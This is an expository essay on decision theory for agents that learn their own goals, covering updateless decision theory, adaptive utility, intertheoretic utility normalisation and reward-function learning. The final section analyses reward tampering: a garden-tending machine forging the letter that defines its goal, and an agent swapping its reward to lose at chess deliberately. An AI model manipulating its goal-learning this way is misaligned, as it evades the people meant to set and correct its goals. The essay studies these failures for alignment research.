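# Decision theory for agents that must learn their own goals

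## What does it mean to choose a policy before the goal is known?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the standard version, the agent starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome (higher is better), and is uncertain only about the world. A smaller literature, scattered across economics, statistics and artificial intelligence, covers agents that start without knowing what they should value and must learn it by observing.

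Take a machine that looks after a garden while the owner is away. One bed is empty and there is time to plant it once. The owner wants either vegetables or flowers there, and the machine thinks the two equally likely. Tomorrow the owner's nephew will send a letter about it, and the nephew gets such things right nine times in ten. Vegetables are worth 10 to an owner who wants vegetables, flowers are worth 8 to an owner who wants flowers, and the wrong crop is worth nothing. (Setting the 10 beside the 8 already assumes a common scale for two different goals, which needs a defence of its own.)

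The machine could wait for the letter, revise its opinion about the owner, and pick the crop that then looks best. Or it could decide tonight what to plant after each possible letter, and follow that rule tomorrow without reconsidering. In this garden both procedures lead to the same choice. In other cases they lead to different choices, and those cases matter a good deal for a machine that is supposed to learn what somebody wants.

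An observation is the information the agent has when it acts, here the letter. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, a mathematical paper on when agents have reason to keep their own decision rules unchanged, also count the agent's memory as part of the observation. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, so with two letters and two crops the machine has four policies to choose from. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has observed anything. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use the same ingredients for agents that make many decisions in a row. In that setting, the observation becomes a history of the agent's actions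 and the environment's response to each, and a policy maps every history to a next action.

### Updateful and updateless choice

An updateful agent conditions its prior on what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. After reading a letter that says "vegetables", the garden machine raises its probability that the owner wants vegetables from 0.5 to 0.9. Planting vegetables now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and planting flowers has 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Statistics courses teach this procedure, and the two best-known decision theories in philosophy, causal and evidential, both follow it. They differ over whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence about facts that the action cannot cause. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, where s is a hidden fact and a is an action, the evidential theory weighs outcomes by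 P(s | a) and the causal theory by P(s).

An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows that policy whatever it then observes. The policy can still tell the agent to act differently after different observations. In the garden example, the best policy prescribes vegetables after one letter and flowers after the other. But because the agent doesn't update its prior, it continues to give weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

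The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Nesov (2009) posed on the forum LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Demski and colleagues' version, which has smaller stakes, Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all of this. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

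An updateful agent refuses to pay after heads, because paying costs $10 and returns nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, against $0 for refusing. In Nesov's original version, the request is for $100 and the prize is $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in advance. Someone who heard about the game beforehand could commit to paying by signing a contract with a third party that sets a stiff penalty for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so it can collect on tails only if it would pay on heads without ever having promised to.

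Whether paying is sensible is still disputed, and Nesov left the question open. One commenter under the post defends paying by imagining that Omega instead tells you that you would have had the prize, except that a simulation showed you refusing to pay. You would then wish you had been the sort of agent who pays, and before the toss this case was exactly as probable as the one where Omega asks for money. Another commenter disagrees because the coin has landed, the deal will never be repeated, and the equal probabilities applied only before the toss. Both commenters' arithmetic is correct, but the first averages over the prior and the second over the possibilities left after the observation, and an agent can't determine which average to use by doing more of either calculation.

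A third exchange in the same thread shows how heavily the updateless answer depends on the prior. It adds a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $100 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. Judged in advance, paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An updateless agent that meets Omega knows which predictor it has met, but cannot use that knowledge to reduce p to zero. This does little harm if the prior is reasonable, since nobody has much reason to expect No-mega. But if the prior is foolish, the agent keeps acting on it even after seeing evidence that would change an updateful agent's decision.

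### One response at a time, or the whole policy

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, UDT for short, on LessWrong in 2009. The first version, which people now call UDT 1.0, deals with one observation at a time:

π(o) = argmax over a of E[ u | π(o) = a ]

Here π is the agent's policy, o is its observation, u is its utility, a ranges over the actions available after o, and E is the expectation under the prior. "Argmax" picks the action that gives the largest value. An updateful evidential agent would instead compute E[ u | o, π(o) = a ], which differs only in also conditioning on o. In counterfactual mugging, o is "heads, and Omega is asking", and the formula compares an expected $45 for paying with $0 for refusing.

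The condition π(o) = a can seem contradictory when a is not the action the agent takes, since a deterministic agent does only one thing after o. Demski and colleagues answer that the condition belongs to the agent's internal language and means roughly "I do a". Until the agent has worked out its policy, that sentence is neither certain nor impossible to the agent, so it can calculate what would follow. The definition is also circular, because π appears on both sides, but programs that can refer to their own code get around this.

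In 2010 Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can also fail to coordinate with itself, which is a worse problem. In Dai's example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B and earn money only if their choices differ. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter explains the payouts to an agent, asks it to press a red or a green button, and then erases its memory of the press but not of the explanation. The experimenter then tells the agent that this is the second time and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing.

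Pressing green twice is best. But a UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to "this is the second time" based partly on what it believes about its response to the first. Suppose it believes that the other press is green with probability g, whatever it does now. Then green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so red is worth more whenever g is less than one third. An agent that starts with g below one third on both occasions presses red twice and gets $5, even though it applies its formula correctly each time. This happens only because the agent knows which press it is making. If the two occasions looked the same to it, it would have a single response to choose, and UDT 1.0 would choose correctly.

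Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π = argmax over c of E[ u | π = c ]

where c runs over complete policies. The button agent now compares four of them, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and takes the first. The repair costs a great deal of computation. An agent with two actions and only twenty possible observations has more than a million policies to compare, and Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic to build a capable agent that settles every response in one big calculation. As an account of what the best advance choice would be, UDT 1.1 is the cleaner of the two, and people who write "UDT" without a number usually mean this one.

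### When advance choice and step-by-step choice agree

Suppose that exactly one of a set of observations is going to come in. The expected utility of a policy then splits into a sum with one term, or branch, for each observation:

E[ u | π ] = sum over o of P(o | π) × E[ u | o, π ]

Two assumptions simplify this. One is that the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, so that P(o | π) is just P(o). The other is that the payoff after o depends on what the agent does after o and on nothing it would have done after some other observation. The sum becomes

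sum over o of P(o) × E[ u | o, π(o) ]

and each response now appears in one term only. To make such a sum as large as possible, it is enough to make each term as large as possible by itself. Within a term P(o) is a fixed positive number, so it cannot change which response comes out best. The best response to o is therefore the action with the highest expected utility given o, and that is the action an updateful agent would take. Apart from ties, the policy that is best in advance and the policy that an agent builds up by deciding step by step are the same policy.

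The garden is a numerical example of this. Each letter has probability 0.5, and each entry in the two middle columns is the amount one branch adds to the total.

| Policy | Branch where the letter says vegetables | Branch where the letter says flowers | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant what the letter says | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Always plant vegetables | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Always plant flowers | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
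| Plant the opposite | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first middle column contains only two different numbers, 4.5 and 0.4. Which one applies depends only on what the machine plants after that letter, not on its plan for the other letter. So picking the larger number in each column separately gives the best row.

Statisticians use this fact all the time. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, a university lecture course, states it for risk, which is expected loss (expected utility with the sign reversed). A decision rule that minimises risk for every possible set of data, using probabilities updated on that data, also has the least risk under the prior. The two assumptions hold in a statistics problem, though people rarely notice them. The data do not depend on what the statistician plans to do with them, and the loss depends on the truth and on the decision actually made.

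Counterfactual mugging violates the assumption about payoffs, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads. It is $100 if the agent would have paid and $0 if it would not. The policy does not affect the probabilities of heads and tails, which are one half each. Paying on heads therefore contributes −$5 to the policy's expected value through the heads branch and +$50 through the tails branch, but an updateful agent that has seen heads counts only the heads branch. This kind of link between branches makes it possible, but not certain, that updateful and updateless agents will disagree. If Omega's prize were $5 instead of $100, paying would be worth −$2.50 in advance, and both kinds of agent would refuse.

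Careful planning doesn't close the gap. Everitt and colleagues call an agent time-inconsistent if it plans an action for some future situation, reaches exactly that situation, and then does something else. They avoid this by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and defining the value of each action recursively, through the value of what the agent will do afterwards, so that its forecasts of its own behaviour come true. An agent like that, warned about Omega before the toss, correctly foresees that it will refuse on heads. It plans to refuse, it refuses, and it has forgone a gamble worth $45. Its plan and its conduct match at every step, and a better plan was available from the start. (Would it rewrite its own decision rule if it could? That is a separate matter.)

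The assumption about probabilities can fail as well. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent to also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars, it leaves the closed box empty. Everitt and colleagues consider a variation in which the agent may first look inside the closed box. Once an updateful agent has looked, it takes both boxes, because doing so gets it a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed box, whatever it saw. The predictor expects this, so the closed box is almost certainly empty. The probability of seeing a million therefore depends partly on what the agent would do if it saw it. The evidential agent would take only the closed box if it hadn't looked, so it avoids looking, even though looking is free. A policy of taking only the closed box, whatever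 is in it, earns the million whether or not the agent looks.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who has criticised functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, objects that the theory requires the agent to ignore money it can see in the box. The agent must choose instead according to what the box would have contained on various suppositions about what the theory recommends. This is a serious complaint for somebody who faces the boxes once and never chose to be the kind of agent they are, because they turn down a certain thousand dollars for the sake of a situation they know is not theirs. The complaint is less serious for an engineer who designs an agent before anybody has filled a box. The engineer really is choosing a policy under the prior, and an agent that takes one box will earn more on average. Much of the interest in UDT comes from people who have the engineer's problem in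 mind.

Within a single problem, the two ways of choosing can agree about one piece of information and disagree about another. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which the agent does not know the coin's bias and starts out considering every bias equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips before the toss that counts. In one version, if the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. The best policy is then to estimate the chance of heads from those flips and pay if it is less than 10/11, where a $10 loss on heads and a $100 gain on tails balance. If nine practice flips all land heads, the estimate is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent, but if ten out of ten land heads, it should refuse.

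In the other version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of handing over the $10, taken across all the practice flips it might have seen. The agent's response to one sequence of flips now affects its payoff in branches where the flips came out differently, so it does best to treat the coin as fair and pay, even after ten heads in a row. An updateless agent therefore learns from the practice flips in the first version and disregards them in the second, using the same formula and the same prior. Demski and colleagues state the general rule that, in a given branch, UDT behaves as if it had updated on its observation when its choice there has a negligible effect on the payoffs of the other branches and on the probabilities of all branches. It is therefore hard to conclude that an agent will fail to learn just because it is updateless, without looking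 at how its choices in one branch affect the others.

All of these agents knew what they wanted. They learned about the world from the coin, the practice flips and the contents of the box, but a dollar was worth the same to them before and after. The nephew's letter is different because it bears on which crop counts as success. The essay *Geometric UDT* starts from the worry that learning what people value sounds like updating on evidence, which UDT never does. It models the unknown goal with a utility function that first checks a fact about what people value and then scores the world accordingly, so the sum over branches can be computed as before. This works well in the garden, because we assumed that an owner who wants vegetables cares only about the bed the machine plants for that owner. But a goal can also attach value to what the machine would have planted if the letter had been different.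 Do choosing in advance and choosing step by step still agree when the agent also learns its utility function from the observation?

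## How can an unknown goal be written into a decision problem?

Writing an unknown goal into a decision problem requires a formula that treats the goal as a variable. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have written several such formulas, which are closely related. They share a difficulty, because each adds up utilities from different goals, and the goals themselves don't determine how much a unit of utility under one goal is worth in units of another.

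### Tastes as an unknown quantity

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced *adaptive utility* in the 1970s to describe people who have to find out what they like. (Nobody knows how much they like cheese, as Herbert Simon had remarked, until they have eaten some.) The utility function contains an unknown parameter θ, and the person has a probability distribution over θ. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, a doctoral thesis that reviews and extends the idea, calls θ the person's state of mind and defines the adaptive utility of a decision d as

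au(d) = sum over θ of P(θ) × u(d | θ)

where u(d | θ) is the utility of d if θ is the true state of mind. News about θ changes P(θ) by Bayes's rule, and the adaptive utility changes with it. The true tastes stay where they were. Houlding insists on this point: people can't choose θ, just as they can't choose whether they really prefer apples to bananas.

A recurring example in the thesis is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 6 and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. For a single lunch, the apple is the better choice, and the shopper can treat the banana as if it were known to be worth its average of 5. Over two lunches, the uncertainty changes the best first choice. Two apples give 12. A banana on the first day gives 5 on average and shows the shopper what bananas are worth, so the second lunch is either a banana worth 10 or an apple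 worth 6. The expected total is 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13, so it is better to start with the banana, even though it looks worse for a single lunch. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment whose return is information.

Ordinary facts can also carry information about θ. Houlding imagines a cake shop whose owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, so a customer can learn something about their own taste from the cake on offer. In the garden example, the nephew's letter also provides information about θ.

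Economists reached a similar formula from the opposite direction. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who is unsure whether they will want salad or steak tonight may strictly prefer a menu with both to either dish alone. Someone who already knew their taste would gain nothing from the extra dish. Kreps took the ranking of menus as the data and showed when it looks like the ranking of a person with several possible future tastes. In later versions of the model the value of a menu M is

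V(M) = sum over s of μ(s) × (max over x in M of U_s(x))

where s is a taste, μ(s) its probability and U_s the utility function that goes with it. The maximum sits inside the sum because the person will know s by the time they choose. In the garden, a menu with only vegetables is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, one with only flowers is worth 4, and one with both is worth 9. That 9 is what the machine could expect if the letter were never wrong.

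### A goal that is a fact and a goal that is a record

For artificial agents the standard starting point is Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey gives the agent a pool of utility functions and weights each of them by its probability given the agent's history of actions and observations. If e is the history so far and h runs over complete histories, the value of an action a is

sum over h of P(h | e, a) × (sum over u of P(u | h) × u(h))

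The weights P(u | h) should be those the agent will have at the end of each possible history, when it has learned all it is going to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what goes wrong if a designer uses the agent's current weights instead. In his example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks it equally likely that it should produce cakes or deaths. It can first ask which is right, and the answer will be conclusive. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever is right, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if the agent scores both futures with its current fifty-fifty weights, asking appears to be worth only 1, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and points out that the mistake is easy to make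 without noticing.

Armstrong's own formula has the same shape as Dewey's but sums over worlds instead of histories:

sum over w of P(w | e, a) × (sum over u of P(C(u) | w) × u(w))

C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. It doesn't require any objective moral truth, since a "moral fact" here is just a fact that the programmers have told the agent to treat as relevant to its values. Unlike Dewey's version, this one allows two worlds to look identical to the agent but differ in which goal is correct. For example, if the letter gets lost in the post, the machine's history is the same whether the owner wants vegetables or flowers. The two formulas give the same answer when the utility functions score only what the agent observes and the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities.

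Now suppose that each world settles the matter completely, so that P(C(u) | w) is always 0 or 1. The inner sum then has one term left, and a single utility function can replace the whole pool:

U(w) = u(w), where u is the utility function that is correct in w

This is the fact-checking utility function from *Geometric UDT*. U contains nothing unknown, because all of the uncertainty is in the probabilities of the worlds. As in the garden example, the assumption is that a value hypothesis scores only the worlds where it is correct.

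It also assumes that there is a fact to look up. Dewey's weights, P(u | h), can also be read as a rule for which goal goes with which history, rather than as an estimate of a fact. The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* reads them this way, with the distribution defining which actions and observations may change the goal.

The garden example shows why the two readings matter. If the goal is what the owner actually wants, a letter that the machine forged is worthless as evidence, because the machine knows who wrote it. But if the designer has defined the goal as whatever is written in the letter, a forged letter counts as much as a real one, and the machine has a reason to forge a letter that sets an easier goal. A learning process that the agent can steer in this way is called riggable. The same formula covers both machines, so a designer who writes down P(u | h) still has to specify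 what those numbers are probabilities of.

### The missing unit

Many utility functions can represent the same person's choices under risk, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks gambles. If an agent has one known goal, it doesn't matter which of these functions it uses. If it averages over several goals, adding a constant to one goal's utility function still makes no difference as long as the agent's policy can't change how probable each goal is, but multiplying one goal's function by a positive number can change which policy is best.

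In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, the LessWrong user Chris_Leong (2019) suggested treating uncertainty about utilities as uncertainty about outcomes. An agent that thinks apples might prove twice as valuable would act as if it might receive twice as many. Scott Garrabrant replied that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and that choosing between humans and chickens in a trolley problem doesn't require an absolute value for either.

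When an agent is uncertain how much two options are worth relative to each other, the one with the higher expected value can depend on which is used as the unit. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be worth two pears or half a pear. If a pear always counts as 1, an apple is worth 1.25 on average, so the agent should take the apple. But if an apple always counts as 1, a pear is worth 1.25 on average, so the agent should take the pear.

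The garden example scored vegetables at 10 and flowers at 8. If we multiply every score under the flower hypothesis by 12, a bed of flowers scores 96 for an owner who wants flowers. This changes the best advance policy, even though that owner's preferences are the same as before.

| Policy | Expected utility, flowers scored 8 | Expected utility, flowers scored 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant what the letter says | 8.1 | 47.7 |
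| Always plant vegetables | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always plant flowers | 4.0 | 48.0 |
| Plant the opposite | 0.9 | 5.3 |

On the new scale the machine should plant flowers even after a letter that asks for vegetables, because a one-in-ten chance of 96 has an expected value of 9.6, while a nine-in-ten chance of 10 has an expected value of 9. If the machine knew for certain what the owner wanted, it would plant that crop on either scale.

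Better evidence makes the scale matter less. If p is the machine's probability that the owner wants vegetables, and someone has multiplied the flower scale by k, then vegetables are the better choice as long as k is below 1.25 × p/(1 − p). That limit is 1.25 with no letter, 11.25 after a letter for vegetables, and about 124 when p is 99 per cent. If an updateful agent keeps learning, most mistakes about scale will therefore eventually stop affecting its choices.

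An updateless agent may still need an exchange rate between two goals after it knows for certain which one is correct. Suppose the letter is infallible, and a seed merchant who can predict as well as Omega makes the machine an offer. If the owner wants vegetables, the merchant asks for part of the crop, worth 2. If the owner wants flowers, the merchant adds flowers worth 3, but only if the machine would have handed over the vegetables in the other case. A policy of handing them over is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so an updateless machine adopts it. If the flower scale is halved, the same policy is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so the machine should refuse. An updateful machine that has read "vegetables" refuses in both cases, since it no longer needs to weigh one goal against the other.

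### Why behaviour does not reveal the scale

The owner's choices between menus can't supply the exchange rate, and *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) explains why. In Kreps's formula each taste contributes μ(s) × U_s, so probability and utility appear only as a product. If μ(s) is replaced by any other positive probability μ̂(s), and U_s by U_s × μ(s)/μ̂(s), every menu keeps its value. The garden menus were worth 5, 4 and 9 with even odds and utilities of 10 and 8. They are worth the same with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and utilities of 25 and 5, since 0.2 × 25 = 5 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. Someone who sees only the choice of menus therefore can't tell whether a taste for vegetables is probable or merely important.

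Sadowski's remedy is to let the menus depend on a public signal. Suppose a retailer signs a contract today for tomorrow's stock. Demand will be high or low, and only the retailer will see which. Consumer confidence will also be high or low, but everyone will see it, so the contract can specify a different menu for each level. Suppose that both levels of confidence are equally likely, and consider menus in which the chance of a large delivery matters only if demand is high. If the retailer would give up at most three percentage points of that chance under low confidence to gain one point under high confidence, high demand must be three times as probable under high confidence as under low. If a similar trade shows that low demand is half as probable under high confidence as under low, the two ratios together imply that high demand has a probability of 0.6 under high confidence and 0.2 under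 low. Once these probabilities are known, the relative scale of the utilities follows.

The method needs a signal that shifts the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are tastes. It also assumes that the signal doesn't change the utility of any taste. Sadowski proves that this assumption can't be tested with data on the choice of contracts.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add data on how often the person later picks each item. If a diner who correctly foresees their own choices ends up ordering steak on three nights in ten, the probability of the steak taste is 0.3, and the utilities can be worked out from the diner's preferences among menus. This works well for repeated choices like dinners but helps little with a garden bed that is planted only once. Both methods also recover an exchange rate already contained in somebody's choices,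 whereas the designer of a value-learning machine has to decide what the rate should be.

### Choosing the weights

One mathematical result narrows the problem. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one value hypothesis without doing worse under another. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that with two hypotheses U and V, and apart from ties, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum aU + bV for some weights a and b. A graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with its expected value under U on the horizontal axis and under V on the vertical axis. If the agent may randomise between policies, the points fill a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of a to b. Harsanyi's theorem in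 welfare economics is a similar result, with the individuals in a society in place of the value hypotheses.

In the garden example, following the letter scores (4.5, 3.6), always planting vegetables scores (5, 0), always planting flowers scores (0, 4), and planting the opposite of what the letter says scores (0.5, 0.4). Only the last policy is wasteful. Following the letter maximises aU + bV when b/a is between about 0.14 and 11.25. Below that range the machine should always plant vegetables, and above it, always flowers. So the result rules out wasteful policies but doesn't determine the weights, and some of the weights it allows amount to ignoring one hypothesis altogether.

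Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, looked for conditions under which averaging utility across hypotheses makes sense. If every hypothesis has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, setting their utilities to 1 and 0 determines the remaining utilities under each hypothesis. Houlding objects that this condition fails in the cases that matter, such as when a shopper may prefer either apples or bananas.

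Houlding's alternative is to ask the person about gambles over outcomes and states of mind together. In one example, a patient isn't sure whether only a quick recovery matters to them or whether side effects matter equally. The patient judges that the best outcome under the second state of mind is as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome under the first and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The worst outcome under the second is as good as the same gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best. If utilities under the first state of mind run from 0 to 1, those under the second run from 0.2 to 0.7, which is half the range. Houlding's thesis makes a small algebra mistake and starts the second scale at 0.3. The method produces a common unit, but nobody can play such a gamble, because nobody chooses their own true tastes. Houlding also concedes that a person who could answer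 all these questions would hardly need a theory of unknown preferences.

Other proposals compute the weights from the shape of each utility function. *Range normalisation* rescales every utility function so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. *Variance normalisation* rescales it so that the variance of its values, their average squared distance from the mean, is one. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare these and several other methods for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They judge the methods by a "principle of equal say", which requires that theories the person finds equally probable have equal influence on what the person does.

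Range normalisation fails that test, they argue, because it ignores everything between the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to an absolutist view on which lying is wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The difference between lying and not lying spans the whole absolutist scale, while saving the family covers only a few ten-billionths of the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if the absolutist view had only one chance in a hundred million, which is very hard to accept.

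Variance normalisation reduces the influence of theories that put every option into one of two categories, but it has a weakness of its own, which an example with ten possible crops illustrates. On hypothesis A, five crops are acceptable (1) and five are unacceptable (0). On hypothesis B, one is ideal (1), one is dreadful (0) and the other eight are middling (0.5). The two hypotheses are equally probable. Crop X is acceptable on A and middling on B, and crop Y is unacceptable on A and ideal on B.

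| Method | Loss under A from planting Y instead of X | Gain under B from planting Y instead of X | Better crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 0.50 | X |
| Variance, ten crops | 2.00 | 2.24 | Y |
| Variance, with Y listed as ten seed varieties | 2.27 | 1.68 | X |

The second and third rows differ only in the seed catalogue. Armstrong's post notes that, in general, duplicate options do not affect range normalisation but do affect the alternatives to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the person's prior probabilities instead of counting them equally, so ten varieties could share the weight of one crop. This helps, but it makes the exchange rate between goals depend on a prior over options that may have nothing to do with either goal.

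Armstrong's second worry concerns whole policies. If the letter may come in blue or black ink, a policy picked at random may plant different crops for the two colours. Its result is then an average of two picks, which varies less than a single pick. Variance normalisation therefore gives more weight to a hypothesis with most of its stakes in worlds where the ink varies, even though ink colour is irrelevant under every hypothesis. Armstrong's post, which reports joint work with the same three philosophers, finds that range normalisation has the best formal properties of the methods it compares. In their own paper, the philosophers tentatively prefer variance normalisation.

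It also matters when the agent normalises. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that an agent that normalises afresh in each decision can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so they recommend normalising once, across all the decisions it might face. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory the person takes seriously. An agent avoids this if it fixes positive weights once and uses them to choose its whole policy, because a policy that is worse under every hypothesis also has a lower weighted sum.

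A commenter under Armstrong's post would rather make a dollar worth the same on every theory, so that behaviour doesn't depend on utopias and catastrophes that will never happen. But the commenter then noticed that if a theory has diminishing returns to money, spending less on it makes each dollar worth more on that theory. Equalising the dollar's value then lowers the theory's weight, so it gets even less money, and in the limit none. Nash bargaining needs no common scale, but it must specify what happens if the parties fail to agree.

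This disagreement doesn't matter for the garden. The two hypotheses are mirror images, so range and variance normalisation both multiply the flower scale by 10/8. The resulting ratio of 1.25 is well inside the band where following the letter is best, and a more reliable letter would widen that band. The disagreement can matter for the merchant's deal, which an updateless machine should accept if b/a is above two thirds and refuse if b/a is below, however reliable the letter is.

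## What happens when the agent's own actions help to decide its goal?

Suppose the garden machine can intercept the post and replace the real letter with a forged one. If its goal is what the owner really wants, forging lowers its expected utility from 8.1 to 5. But if its goal is whatever the letter says, waiting for the real letter gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Forging a letter that asks for vegetables gives 10, so the machine does best by choosing its own goal.

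Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent has an incentive of this kind. "Online" means that the agent learns its goal while pursuing it. A designer could instead finish the learning first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this arrangement. The designer supplies a fixed set of choices between pairs of event sequences, and the agent optimises a proxy goal fitted to those choices. The agent can't tamper with choices that people made before it started. But if it later finds a way to score well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted, no new feedback arrives to correct the proxy. The main attraction of online learning is that it allows such corrections.

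### From histories to goals

In Armstrong and colleagues' framework, a history of actions and observations is complete once the agent has taken its last action and seen the result. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent has a prior over environments. A reward function R gives every complete history a number, so it does the job of a utility function. A reward-function learning process supplies P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function given the complete history h. The value of a policy π is

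V(π) = sum over h of P(h | π) × (sum over R of P(R | h) × R(h))

which has the same shape as Dewey's formula.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, so that the agent can only find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be probabilities Q(R | m), one for each reward function R and environment m, such that for every complete history h

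P(R | h) = sum over m of P(m | h) × Q(R | m)

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about m, but they don't appear in Q.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift its expected result. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, each weighted by P(R | h). Then

sum over h of P(h | g, π) × e(h)

must be the same for every policy π, whatever partial history g the agent starts from. With two candidates, this means that the expected final probability of each one doesn't depend on the policy. If the sum does depend on the policy, the process is *riggable*.

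Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it may have after seeing the evidence. An agent that can only learn about m therefore can't plan to become more confident in a particular reward function.

### A child who asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1. The child's only action is to ask the mother or the father. R_B has probability 1 after the answer "banker", and R_D has probability 1 after "doctor". This rule stays the same throughout the example, and only the child's prior about the parents changes.

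Suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine, so there are two possible environments. Let R_B be right when both parents would say "banker" and R_D be right when both would say "doctor". The formula with Q then reproduces the child's learning rule exactly, so the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Now suppose that the parents' answers are independent, so each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. Asking either parent is still worth 5.5 and still leads to R_B half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, as the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" shows. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is as likely as the one where both parents would say "banker", and R_B has probability 1. That probability is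 the average of R_B's probabilities in the two environments, so R_B must have probability 1 in both. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning gives R_D probability 1 in the first environment. R_B and R_D can't both have probability 1 in the same environment, so no Q exists.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to R_B and a reward of 10, and asking the father leads to R_D and a reward of 1. The process is now riggable. The child learns nothing new from either answer, and asks the mother because her answer makes the reward easy to get. The choice also depends on the arbitrary scale of the two reward functions. If every score under R_D were multiplied by 20, the child would ask the father.

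### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. The reward function that favours white has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. If it would win half the games it tries to win and can lose almost any game it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

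A commenter under the forum post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* suggests an analogy with medical statistics. A drug that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, although it affects every patient. Unriggable learning is like this drug, while uninfluenceable learning is like a drug that affects no patient at all. The swap reverses the agent's goal after both heads and tails, and the two reversals cancel out only on average.

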